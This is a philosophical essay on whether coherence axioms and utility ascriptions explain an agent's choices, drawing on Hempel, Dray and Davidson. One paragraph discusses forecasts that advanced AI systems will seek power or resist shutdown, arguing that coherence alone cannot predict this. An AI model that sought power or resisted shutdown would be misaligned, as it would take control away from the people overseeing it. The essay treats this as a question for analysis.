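# Whether coherence axioms explain an agent's choices or only redescribe them

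## What it means to explain a choice by coherence

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be an animal, a firm or a computer program. The theory centres on a short list of conditions on preferences, called the coherence axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, an observer can assign a number to every outcome and describe the agent as if it were always maximising that number. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this description explains the agent's choices or only restates them.

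An agent picks tea over coffee, and coffee over water. An observer assigns 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water, and calls the numbers utilities. Asked why the agent picked tea over coffee, the observer replies that tea has more utility for it. But the observer gave tea the larger number because the agent picked tea, so the reply only repeats the choice. It is a redescription, meaning a statement that summarises observed choices and implies nothing beyond them.

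But the same numbers also rank tea above water, a pair nobody has offered the agent yet. This is a real forecast, because the agent can prove it wrong by picking water. The two recorded choices don't imply the forecast on their own. The observer also had to assume that the agent's choices line up in a single order, as numbers always do.

### Preferences, utilities and axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a rough definition of preference, on which an agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing. This leaves open what sort of thing a preference is. Behaviourists, whose view economists know as revealed preference theory, hold that utilities and probabilities only summarise dispositions to choose. Mentalists hold that they measure real inner states that cause choices. Dietrich and List (2016),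 in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. The usual explanation is that Franz prefers to drink coffee and believes Starbucks has some and his office has none. Mentalists consider that preference and belief as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either, while behaviourists consider them a convenient way to organise facts about where Franz goes. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists, as do most philosophers who work on decisions.

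A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the drinks case, only the order of the numbers matters. The observer could have used 100, 7 and 0 and fitted the two choices equally well, so we can't conclude from 3 and 1 that the agent likes tea three times as much as water.

The size of the gaps between utilities starts to matter once the options involve chance. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent can have coffee for certain, or toss a coin and get tea on heads and water on tails. If tea, coffee and water have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss averages 2, the same as coffee. If they have utilities of 100, 7 and 0, the toss averages 50, well above coffee's 7. To decide between the two sets of numbers, the observer has to offer gambles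 and vary the odds until the agent is indifferent. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built their theory on it. If the agent is indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of tea and a 1/4 chance of water, then coffee has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where water is 0 and tea is 1.

The observer can now forecast many choices that aren't in the record. For example, a 40% chance of tea, with water otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, while an even chance of coffee or water has an expected utility of 0.375, so the agent should take the chance of tea.

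Forecasts of this kind lean on four coherence axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, it ranks tea at least as high as water.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks coffee between tea and water, then at some odds it is indifferent between coffee and a gamble on tea or water.
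- Independence: if the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water, because the chance of water is the same in both.

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfying given axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the best-known one, for the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

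The strength of even the mildest-looking axiom, completeness, depends on how we interpret preference. For a behaviourist it is almost trivially true, because the agent has to pick something and whatever it picks counts as preferred. For a mentalist it is a substantial claim, since someone might have no view on how two options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks, for example, whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

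An agent violates transitivity if it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. No utility function fits these preferences, since tea's number would have to be higher than coffee's, coffee's higher than water's, and water's higher than tea's. If the agent starts with a cup of tea, it will pay a penny to swap the tea for water, another to swap the water for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It then has tea again but is three pence poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and an agent is exploitable if it will accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.

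### Norms, descriptions and explanations

The money pump argument gives an agent a reason to have transitive preferences. It doesn't show that any particular agent has them, let alone that having them makes the agent choose as it does. People use the axioms as norms when they say that preferences ought to satisfy them, as descriptions when they report that an agent's preferences do satisfy them, and as explanations when they claim that an agent chose as it did because it maximises utility.

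An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how using coherence axioms as norms differs from using them as descriptions or explanations. They asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, most took the certain option. When it was between losing 400 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of losing none, most took the gamble. The two choices are the same but worded differently. If the axioms are norms, these people made a mistake. If the axioms are meant to describe their preferences over numbers of survivors, the description is false. And an explanation of what they did has to mention the wording, which people should ignore according to the norm. The difficulty is outcome individuation, which means deciding which differences between outcomes count when an observer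 describes preferences.

Buchak (2009) discusses this case in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book of the same title. Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can guide one's own decisions, assess other people's, and explain or predict behaviour. Buchak finds this mostly convincing but resists his further conclusion that the theory can't do any of these things. In a step that applies directly to the tea drinker, Bermúdez argues that if utility is by definition a measure of what the agent chooses, it cannot identify what causes the choices and has only limited use in predicting them.

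If a utility function only summarizes an agent's choices, an observer who has seen the agent choose tea over water can still predict that it will keep doing so, but the function doesn't explain why the pattern should continue.

### What an explanation would have to add

The covering-law account is one of the oldest philosophical accounts of what turns a description into an explanation. On this account, an explanation derives an event from particular facts and a general law. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), used an example from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing dishes, Dewey moved some glass tumblers from hot suds to a plate, upside down, and saw soap bubbles swell out from under the rims and then shrink back. The particular facts are that the glass was hot, the air inside was cool, and a film of soapy water sealed the rim. The laws concern gases and heat.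 The glass warmed the air, which expanded and pushed the film outwards, and the bubbles shrank as everything cooled.

Hempel pointed out that a valid deduction can fail to explain its conclusion. For example, "the bubbles expanded" follows from "the bubbles expanded and then receded", but this doesn't explain why they expanded, because the premise already contains the conclusion and the deduction uses no law. "It chose tea because tea has more utility" has the same defect whenever "more utility" only means "chosen".

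Laws also differ from generalisations that are true by accident. In Hempel's example, every member of a certain school board in 1964 is bald, but that gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. The gas law does support the claim that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if somebody had heated it at constant pressure. This difference matters for the claim that "this agent maximises utility". If the claim only lists past choices, it is like the generalisation about the school board. If it also holds for choices the agent never faced, it is more like a law, although one that covers a single agent. Hempel thought that explanations of rational action could fit his account, but other philosophers disagreed.

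A bridge principle links a theory's own terms to something that people can identify independently of the theory. Hempel came to divide a theory into internal principles, which describe the entities and processes it posits, and bridge principles, which connect those to vocabulary already in use (Lutz 2024, *On Hempel on Hempel*). *Theories in Science*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of principles that relate electrons to voltage and current. On Hempel's view, a theory without such links explains nothing and cannot be tested. A bridge principle for utility might connect the number for tea to how long the agent has gone without a drink, what it reports when asked, or activity in some part of its brain. Defining utility by choice also links it to observation, but only to the choices that need explaining.

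An agent's mechanism is the set of parts and processes inside it that produce its choices. Someone can know what goes in and what comes out without knowing the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial, which can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how. To describe the mechanism of a nerve impulse, a biologist must cite the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. How much of this detail a good explanation needs is disputed.

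### Three tests

These ideas suggest three questions to put to any claim that an agent's utilities explain its choices.

An ascription passes the prediction test if it predicts new choices. When a researcher fits utilities to an agent's recorded choices, matching those same choices doesn't show that the utilities can predict new ones. The least demanding check uses held-out choices, which are of the same kind but were not used in the fitting, such as a choice of tea over water. Dietrich and List point out that when a perfectly well-behaved agent makes simple choices without risk, its ranking and its full set of choices correspond one to one, so the ranking adds nothing for an observer who already knows all the choices. A transfer test is more demanding because it checks whether utilities fitted in one kind of task predict behaviour in a different kind, for example whether an agent that picks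 tea on a questionnaire will also walk further to get it.

An ascription passes the what-if test if it correctly predicts what would happen under different conditions. Philosophers who tie causation to intervention treat this as central to explanation. In one of their examples, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them. The bare numbers 3, 2 and 1 do badly on the test because they contain no information about what the agent would pick late at night, or after four cups of tea. A function that made the utility of tea depend on the hour and on the last cup would do better, at least within some range. Such limits are normal in science. For example, the law relating a spring's pull to its extension no longer holds if the spring is stretched too far.

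An ascription of utilities passes the mechanism test if it corresponds to something inside the agent that produces the choice. Suppose one computer program stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water, and picks whichever drink has the larger number. Another stores three separate rules: tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. Both programs make the same choice from every pair, so an observer would fit the same utilities to both. Changing water's number from 1 to 4 in the first program makes it choose water over both other drinks. Reversing the rule about tea and water in the second program makes its choices form a cycle. Only the first program contains something that corresponds to the utilities.

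Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A homeomorphic model captures both an agent's behaviour and the process that produces it, while a paramorphic model captures only the behaviour. They apply the distinction to the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple from a bowl holding a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or may want the host's good opinion. Both explanations predict the same choices at the table, but they could predict different ones if the host left the room.

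How strictly to apply the mechanism test is debatable. Dietrich and List argue that a state counts as a preference largely because of its role in motivating action, and that it need not be identical with a particular brain process. They also argue that scientists should provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories posit. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts preferences merely because nobody can see them. It is less helpful against doubts about whether the theory works for the agent in question, because it assumes the theory succeeds.

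The tests matter for artificial intelligence because several writers have based forecasts about advanced AI systems on the claim that these systems will be coherent. They reason that training will tend to remove preferences that leave a system exploitable, and that the resulting system will choose as if it maximised expected utility. Even if they are right, coherence alone doesn't determine what an agent will choose. An agent that ranks water above coffee and coffee above tea is exactly as coherent as the tea drinker. To predict that a system will seek power or resist shutdown, a forecaster also needs to know something about what it prefers, and needs those preferences to hold in situations that nobody has yet observed. The same is true for anyone who concludes that a system is safe because its fitted utilities look harmless.

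## Hempel's covering-law account of rational action and Dray's objection

Hempel thought that "Henry put on galoshes because the streets were slushy" could be an explanation of the same kind as "the bubbles swelled because the air in the glass warmed up". He treated "Henry is rational" as a claim about Henry that could turn out to be false, and added a law about how rational people behave. Whether this works depends mostly on the law. If it does, "the agent is coherent" can help to explain a choice in the same way.

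### The general model

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), by Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, sets out the conditions a covering-law explanation must meet. The description of the event must follow deductively from the premises, which must include at least one law that the deduction needs. The premises must also be true and have empirical content, meaning that some observation could in principle count against them.

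Hempel later added statistical explanations, in which the premises only make the event probable. He counted these as complete explanations, partly because physicists had come to accept statistical laws as basic laws of nature.

Sometimes an argument of this kind explains only a less specific version of the event we asked about. Hempel took an example from Sigmund Freud, who noticed that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes under the correct September date. Freud had few patients at the time, and one had announced that she would arrive on 20 October, so he concluded that he had wished the month were already over. If it is a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes, it follows that Freud's slip would express his wish in some way, but not that he would write that particular date. Hempel called this a partial explanation. Explanations that cite only coherence are also partial,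 because coherence alone usually allows more than one choice.

Hempel also held that a good explanation could have served as a prediction, if somebody had known the premises beforehand. Merrilee Salmon, in *Explanation in the Social Sciences*, defends him against the common misreading that he thought somebody always could have known them. Before a murder, for example, there may be no way to tell that the murderer's rage is strong enough to make him kill.

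### The schema for action

Hempel's schema for explaining an action has four lines. Here each is filled in with Henry, a character he uses elsewhere in the same essay:

1. A was in a situation of type C. (Henry wanted to go out and keep his feet dry, believed that the streets were slushy and that galoshes would help, and wasn't in too much of a hurry to put them on.)
2. A was a rational agent. (Henry was disposed, at that time, to do whatever best served his goals given his beliefs.)
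3. In C, any rational agent will do x. (Anyone with that disposition, those wants and those beliefs will put on galoshes.)
4. So A did x. (Henry put on his galoshes.)

The "situation" in line 1 includes Henry's state of mind as well as the weather. If it covered only the slush, line 3 would be false, because a rational man who thinks the streets are dry leaves his galoshes at home. Line 2 applies to a particular time because Hempel didn't think rationality was permanent. A man who reasons well in the morning may reason badly later, when he is tired or in pain.

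Hempel didn't require rational agents to have good evidence for their beliefs. Someone who walks around a ladder because he believes, without evidence, that walking under it brings bad luck can still count as rational. To explain the detour, we need to know what he believed, but not necessarily why he believed it. The coherence axioms are equally permissive about what an agent prefers.

It isn't always clear what x is in "Any rational agent will do x". When the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes, Hempel follows the widely accepted criterion of maximising expected utility. When the agent doesn't know them, there is no agreed criterion, so x is indefinite until somebody specifies one. Hempel imagines that you may draw one ball from either of two urns and keep it. The first urn holds platinum and lead balls and the second holds gold and silver ones, in unknown proportions. Your utilities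 for platinum, gold, silver and lead are 1000, 100, 10 and 1. A cautious rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is better than the other's, so you draw from the second urn and get at least silver. An optimistic rule, maximax, picks the option whose best outcome is better than the other's, so you draw from the first urn and hope for platinum.

### Dray's principle of action

William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain actions perfectly well without a law of this kind. One of his examples is the historian G. M. Trevelyan's account of why Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688, which left William of Orange free to invade England. According to Trevelyan, Louis was annoyed with the English king and calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe. He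 was wrong about the civil war, but once we know what he expected, we can see the point of what he did.

Dray thought that when we ask why somebody acted, we usually want to see that the action was the thing to do, given the agent's own beliefs, purposes and principles. The historian reconstructs a calculation that leads from these to the action. The agent need not have gone through it consciously. If he saw immediately what to do, the historian can supply the calculation he would have given if asked afterwards to account for his action.

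Dray called the general statement behind such an explanation a principle of action: in a situation of type C, the thing to do is x. If it were a law that everybody in C does x, one exception would show that the law needed changing. The principle can still hold despite exceptions, because people don't always do the sensible thing, and it still explains the actions of those who did. Dray conceded that many exceptions would count against a principle, but he didn't think they would force anyone to give it up.

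Dray thought that we look for reasons first and turn to empirical laws when we can't find any. He didn't claim that every action has a rationale. For example, between 1658 and 1660 General Monck moved from supporting Cromwell's regime to restoring the king, by a route so confusing that one historian Dray quotes wanted to hand the whole period over to a psychologist.

Hempel replied that a principle of action can't explain why anything happened. Suppose Henry was in situation C, where the appropriate thing to do was to put on galoshes. It follows that putting them on would have been rational, but not that he did so, or even that he probably did, because people often fail to do what is appropriate. To explain his action, we need to add that Henry was disposed to do the appropriate thing, and replace the principle with a statement of what people with that disposition do. This gives us Hempel's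 schema again. Hempel quotes the philosopher John Passmore, who likewise objected that a reason can justify what somebody did without having influenced them at all.

Hempel is right about the missing premise, but Dray's kind of appraisal is still needed, because nobody can fill in the x in line 3 without first working out what would have been appropriate in C. Hempel partly concedes this when he says that ideas about how people ought to reason may influence the criteria we choose for "rational agent", much as they influence the design of intelligence tests. Once we have chosen the criteria, though, whether somebody meets them is a factual question.

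The money pump argument falls short of an explanation in the same way. The threat of a sure loss helps explain an agent's actual choices only if the agent is disposed to avoid such losses, or if some process has eliminated agents that weren't.

### An empty law or a false one

Line 3 of the schema faces a dilemma, half of which Salmon presents using decision theory's definition of rationality. If a rational agent is by definition one that maximises expected utility, and putting on galoshes maximises expected utility in C, then "any rational agent in C will put on galoshes" is just the result of a calculation. Nothing Henry or anyone else does could count against it. It therefore lacks the empirical content that Hempel required of a law, and Salmon compares explanations that use it to explanations in mathematics. Whether Henry is rational remains a factual question, but if our only evidence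 that he is rational is that he put on his galoshes, the explanation is circular.

The other option is to define "rational agent" without mentioning doing x in C, for example as someone who does well on reasoning tests and usually plans sensibly. The law then has content, but it is false, because sensible planners sometimes go out in the slush without galoshes. Many of the people whose answers to Tversky and Kahneman's disease question changed with the wording would presumably have counted as sensible planners too.

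We could weaken the law to say that a rational agent in C will probably do x. Hempel used this wording in an earlier version, which *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) presents alongside Dray's schema. But people can revise or reject the policies they have lived by, so they sometimes do improbable things. *Explaining the Explainers*, a later article, gives the example of Thomas Becket, who changed his way of life when he became archbishop. It is hard to see how a law about what is probable would explain such actions.

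Hempel answers the charge of emptiness mainly by arguing that rationality is a disposition that shows itself in many ways. He starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a window that breaks because a stone hits it and because the glass is brittle. Hempel points out that we need both facts, since brittle glass can stay whole for years and stones bounce off steel. But "brittle things break when struck" looks like a definition of "brittle", so a critic could call this explanation empty too. Hempel grants that the objection has some weight when a disposition shows itself in only one way.

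It has much less weight for magnetism. Iron filings cling to the ends of a magnetic bar, and one end of the bar attracts the north pole of a compass needle while the other repels it. Either test could be treated as part of the definition of "magnetic". But accepting both implies that every iron bar that passes the compass test will also pass the filings test, which is a discovery about iron that no definition could guarantee. Statements that each look like definitions can together have empirical consequences.

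The claim that the tea drinker is coherent can have content in the same way. Its choices from the three pairs of drinks are separate manifestations of one ranking, and transitivity rules out some combinations of them, so the claim could have been false. The claim loses this content if the observer may redescribe the drinks after every surprise, because some utility function will then fit any behaviour.

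Salmon doubts Hempel's answer because it requires someone to specify suitable tests for rationality, and she thinks this project inherits the problems of behaviourism. Hempel admitted that our ideas about belief, desire and rationality don't belong to a theory nearly as broad or explicit as the theory of electromagnetism. So his answer shows that "Henry is rational" can have empirical content, but how much depends on which tests we agree on in advance.

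### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Writing down those tests is hard because no belief or desire leads to a particular action by itself. If Henry wants a drink of water, he will drink what he is offered only if he believes it is drinkable. His belief that the streets are slushy will lead him to put on galoshes only if he wants dry feet. If he goes out without them, we can't tell whether he overlooked the slush or doesn't mind wet feet. Hempel concluded that we can use behaviour to test a claim about someone's beliefs only in combination with a claim about their goals, and vice versa.

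We can often get around this by finding out about one of them separately. For example, if we have good grounds to think Henry is honest, we can ask him whether he thinks it is slushy. A deeper problem is that, to work out Henry's goals from his actions, we assume he does whatever best serves his goals given his beliefs. This is the same assumption that line 2 was supposed to add as a factual premise. If we always make it, we will explain every apparent lapse by saying we were wrong about his beliefs or goals, and nothing will ever count as evidence that he was irrational.

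Hempel agreed that we often do this but denied that we always have to. Someone may overlook a fact he knows, forget part of what he wants, or make a logical mistake in deciding what to do. If Henry says he wants dry feet, remarks on the slush, and then runs out in his slippers to catch the postman, the best explanation may be that he forgot about the slush in his hurry. We can keep our view of his beliefs and goals and conclude that he wasn't being rational at that moment.

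A historical case shows how easy it is to assume rationality again without noticing. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck, hoping to provoke France into war, edited a telegram from the Prussian king so that the king appeared to have insulted a French envoy. Bismarck's memoirs give his reasons in unusual detail, but Hempel found the explanation incomplete. Bismarck must have considered other ways of editing the text, and he doesn't say why he rejected them. Hempel noticed that we assume Bismarck was rational if we infer that he must have thought them less promising because he didn't choose them. He also noted that Bismarck's reasons don't explain why he thought of editing the telegram in the first place.

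David Papineau, whose view Salmon discusses, accepts a stronger law than Hempel's, that agents always do what has the greatest expected desirability for them. He tries to keep this law from being empty by letting us infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its past actions and the norms of its society, but not from the action we are trying to explain. If the agent then does something unexpected, we may revise our view of its beliefs and desires, as physicists revise auxiliary assumptions to protect a central theory. If the revision involves beliefs or desires we wouldn't expect the agent to have, it should lead to new claims that we can test independently.

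Salmon still thinks that Papineau's law has no empirical content. This is a fair complaint about the law taken alone, but a researcher who follows Papineau's restrictions can be wrong about the next action. Checking fitted utilities against held-out choices likewise allows a prediction to fail. The restrictions achieve nothing, however, if the researcher can always explain a failed prediction by finding another desire and never has to test for that desire separately.

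Beliefs and desires are easier to separate in the laboratory. Hempel describes an experiment by Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel (1957), who gave people a series of choices between two gambles. People could win or lose a small amount of money on each gamble, depending on something like the roll of a die with unusual markings. The researchers' theory let them measure each person's subjective probabilities and utilities independently of each other, and the choices fitted expected utility maximisation quite well. The subjective probabilities generally differed from the real odds, even when people could know those odds, and the utilities weren't proportional to the money.

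This experiment is some of the best evidence in Hempel's essay that "maximises expected utility" can be a testable claim about people. Hempel acknowledges that it covers only simple choices under tight experimental control. It also gives a strange picture of acting for reasons, because people normally don't know their subjective probabilities and utilities and so can't take them into account. Hempel says that they act as if they were trying to maximise expected utility. The experiment therefore does better on the prediction test than on the mechanism test.

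### Interpretivists and sceptics about laws

Other critics think that Hempel was wrong to look for laws of action at all. One group, whom Salmon calls interpretativists, holds that a reason gives an action its meaning but doesn't cause it. The historian R. G. Collingwood distinguished the outside of an event, its bodily movements, from its inside, the thoughts involved. If one person cuts another with a knife, we may not be able to tell from the movements alone whether it is surgery, an assault, a ritual or an accident. Once we know the thought behind the cut, we know what the action was, and for Collingwood we also know why it happened.

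Peter Winch made a similar argument about social rules. Killing an animal counts as a sacrifice only in a society that has the practice of sacrifice. The practice doesn't cause the killing to be a sacrifice, any more than being a triangle causes a figure's angles to add up to 180 degrees. Winch accepted that someone who knows a society's rules can often predict what its members will do, but he denied that such predictions rest on causal laws.

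Davidson replied, as Salmon reports it, that two events can be linked by both meaning and causation. Suppose rust makes a bridge collapse. "The cause of the collapse caused the collapse" is true because of what it means, but the rust still caused the collapse. How we describe two events can make a sentence about them trivially true, but it doesn't change whether one caused the other. So Henry's reasons may have caused his action even if we can't fully describe the action without mentioning them. Davidson nevertheless denied that any strict law connects reasons as such with actions.

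The anthropologist Clifford Geertz compared his work to medical diagnosis, in which a doctor fits symptoms into an intelligible pattern without trying to predict anything. This comparison supports Hempel's view more than Geertz's. Diagnosing a patient's spots as measles is informative because measles has typical symptoms that appear in a typical order, and Hempel allowed statistical regularities of this kind.

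Salmon's nomological sceptics doubt that social scientists have any laws to put in line 3, and some doubt that they ever will. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the best generalisations in social science differ from laws because researchers keep them despite known counterexamples, nobody states exactly when they apply, and we can't clearly infer from them what would happen in other circumstances. One of his examples is Oscar Newman's finding that crime rates rise with a building's height up to thirteen floors and then level off.

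Salmon answers that a statistical law can hold despite exceptions, and that laws in physics also rely on unstated conditions. Hempel's example is a pair of bar magnets hanging close together on fine threads. In theory they should line up, but a strong draught or another magnetic field would prevent it, and the laws of magnetism don't specify everything that could interfere. Salmon doesn't defend Newman's finding as a law. It might be useful to someone designing a housing project, but the finding itself needs to be explained.

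A third group, the critical theorists of the Frankfurt School, worry that laws of behaviour make existing social arrangements look inevitable. Salmon replies that an explanation based on such laws shows only what had to happen, or was likely to, given the circumstances, which people remain free to change.

The sceptics' worry about unstated conditions is harder to dismiss for rational action than for magnets. Hempel suggested thinking of a rational agent as an idealisation, like an ideal gas. No real gas obeys the ideal gas laws exactly, but many come close at high temperature and low pressure, and physicists have more complicated laws that account for much of the remaining error. For people, Hempel could offer only a vague, open-ended list of favourable conditions, such as a clearly structured and fairly simple problem, an agent intelligent enough to solve it, and nothing to disturb the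 agent's deliberation. A physicist can measure a gas's temperature and pressure before predicting how it will behave, but Hempel had no comparable way to tell in advance whether Henry would be rational on a given morning.

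## Whether reasons need laws that link them to mechanisms

A thermometer links the word "temperature" in the theory of gases to a reading that anyone can check. Critics often complain that utility explanations have no such links to anything outside the theory. They may mean that nobody has specified what counts as a preference, that nobody has worked out what the agent wants and believes in the case at hand, or that nobody knows which states inside the agent function as belief and utility. Each complaint calls for a different bridge principle, meaning a different kind of link between the theory and something outside it.

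### Three kinds of bridge principle

Suppose a man chooses an apple over a pear. According to decision theory, he chose the fruit with the greater expected utility for him.

A measurement principle specifies which behaviour counts as choosing or preferring something. *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (Suppes, 1985) quotes at length Davidson's example of the apple and the pear, which shows why this needs specifying. A man who takes the apple may have wanted whatever was on his left, or was red, or caught his eye first. To rule these out, a researcher could offer him both fruits twenty times, vary their positions and colours, and count him as preferring apples if he usually takes the apple. The researcher could then predict his twenty-first choice, but still wouldn't know why he prefers apples.

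A situation principle states what people of a certain kind want and believe in a certain setting. Sociologists who use rational choice theory call such statements bridge assumptions. For example, a researcher might assume that people at business lunches want to keep their clothes clean and believe that pears drip. The researcher can then predict that the man will take the apple, without having seen him choose a fruit before, and that he will be less fussy at home in an old shirt. The researcher couldn't derive this prediction from the coherence axioms alone. The assumption could be wrong, so the researcher should check it, perhaps by seeing whether the same guests avoid the soup.

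A realisation principle identifies the inner states that function as belief and utility. For example, certain cells in the man's brain might fire faster the more he values the fruit he is looking at. If so, a researcher could find out whether he compares the fruits each time or grabs the apple out of habit, and predict how an injury to those cells would change his choices.

### Davidson's argument against strict laws

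Davidson argues in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that reasons cause actions, but that no strict law connects reasons with physical states. If he is right, nobody will find an exact realisation principle.

Like Passmore, he starts from the fact that a reason can justify an action without having influenced it. When we say that the lunch guest took the apple because he wanted to keep his shirt clean, we mean that this wish helped produce the action, so reasons are causes.

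Davidson next assumes that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events. A strict law has no exceptions, not even under a clause such as "other things being equal". But it may describe the events in very different terms from ours. In one of his examples, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The relevant law will be about things like air pressure and wind, not page numbers. In the same way, a wish can make a man reach for an apple even if the strict law doesn't mention wishes.

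Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), compares finding out what people believe and want to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we might conclude that we had measured them badly or that they had changed shape, because we can't assign lengths to things that don't obey it. Davidson thinks something similar holds for preferences. He doubts we can clearly say what should convince us that someone preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, all at the same time. We can make sense of a preference only if the person's attitudes mostly fit together.

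This doesn't yet distinguish minds from rods, since measuring either depends on a whole pattern of relations. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, accepts that this is true of every system of measurement. For him, the difference is that we use our own standards of good reasoning to work out what somebody else is thinking. A physicist also tries to make sense of the data, but doesn't have to apply those standards to the rods.

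Suppose that a strict law linked a certain brain state to the belief that the pear is ripe. A scan shows that the man is in this state, but he calls the pear rock hard, refuses to bite it and asks the cook to stew it. The law implies that he believes the pear is ripe, even though he doesn't by the standards we use for attributing beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that a strict link would let physical conditions override the demand that a person's attitudes make sense together. Davidson concludes that there are no such laws.

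He also points out that attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour have failed. For example, defining a man's belief that there is life on Mars as making the sound "yes" when he hears the question works only if he understands English, means to make the sound, and is answering the question. Adding each of these conditions brings another mental state into the definition.

Davidson calls the resulting position anomalous monism. Mental events that cause or are caused by physical events must fall under strict laws. Only physics can supply such laws, so these mental events are also physical events. But no strict law links kinds of thought to kinds of physical event. Davidson accepts that two events can't differ mentally without also differing physically.

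He also allows rough generalisations about reasons, for example that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he gets the chance and no other desire overrides this one. But as with Hempel's rational agents, we can't check the conditions in advance. Often we learn that another desire was stronger only when the man doesn't eat the omelette.

Davidson admits that he cannot prove that the mental is irreducible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* examines several attempts to do better, including one by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that one brain state always accompanied believing both that it is raining and that rain wets the streets, and that another always accompanied believing that the streets are wet. Reason requires anyone with the first two beliefs to have the third, but whether the first brain state leads to the second depends on how brains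 happen to work. If the links between beliefs and brain states were strict, a requirement of reason would follow from an accident of biology, or the accident from the requirement, and Kim thinks this is unacceptable. But his argument assumes that the rule about beliefs has no exceptions, and people often fail to draw obvious conclusions. The entry finds a version with weaker rules promising but leaves open whether it works.

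The case of the scan isn't decisive either. If the brain state had matched people's beliefs a million times, we might decide the man was joking about the pear. Davidson gives a good reason to doubt that exact laws of this kind exist, but he doesn't rule out very reliable ones.

### What the choice experiments found

Davidson's view of decision theory came partly from testing it. In their 1957 experiment, Davidson, Suppes and Siegel had to separate subjective probabilities from utilities when they could observe only choices. They used Ramsey's method, which Lee (2010) explains with small gambles in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*.

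The researcher first looks for an event E for which the person doesn't care which way round the prizes go. One gamble pays $11 if E happens and nothing if it doesn't. The other pays nothing if E happens and $11 if it doesn't. Write p for the probability the person gives to E, and u for utility. If the person is indifferent between the gambles and maximises expected utility, then

p × u($11) + (1 − p) × u($0) = p × u($0) + (1 − p) × u($11).

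If $11 and nothing have different utilities, this can hold only when p is one half. The researcher has then found an event that the person considers as likely as not, without knowing how much the person values money.

We can then use the same event to measure utilities. We set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $11 at 1. If the person is indifferent between $4 for certain and either gamble, then $4 has a utility of 0.5. If they are indifferent between $1.50 for certain and a gamble on E that pays $4 or nothing, then $1.50 has a utility of 0.25. We can use these utilities to measure other probabilities. If the person is indifferent between $1.50 and a ticket that pays $11 if a particular horse wins, they give the horse a one-in-four chance of winning.

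The method works only if the person's preferences stay the same while the researcher asks the questions. Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith tested whether they do. Their subjects chose between every pair in a small set of alternatives, then faced the same choices again in later sessions. The alternatives were complicated enough that subjects couldn't remember their earlier choices. The subjects received no payment until the end, so they couldn't learn from the results.

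The researchers counted violations of transitivity, which became steadily rarer, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. Davidson concluded that a theory like Ramsey's, which describes preferences at a single time, couldn't predict choices accurately even under careful control, because merely making choices changed later ones.

He also combined each person's choices from all the sessions and took the alternative they had picked more often from each pair as their real preference. Almost no cycles remained. It looked to him as if people's values had been consistent from the start and they had become better at acting on them. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

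As a philosopher, he drew a different lesson from the results, which was how easily we can interpret choices as consistent. We tend to say cycles were never real if they fade without any teaching, and when someone's usual choices fit a ranking, we treat the others as mistakes. He thought we have to find a good deal of consistency in people to describe them as having preferences at all.

The evidence for underlying values is weaker than Davidson suggests. The combined record includes the later sessions, when people were nearly consistent, and including them would have removed many early cycles even if people had begun with no settled ranking. A better test would check whether the early choices alone already leaned towards the final ranking. The hypothesis that people had stable values and made random mistakes can also be tested, because it predicts that most mistakes will involve alternatives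 close together in the ranking.

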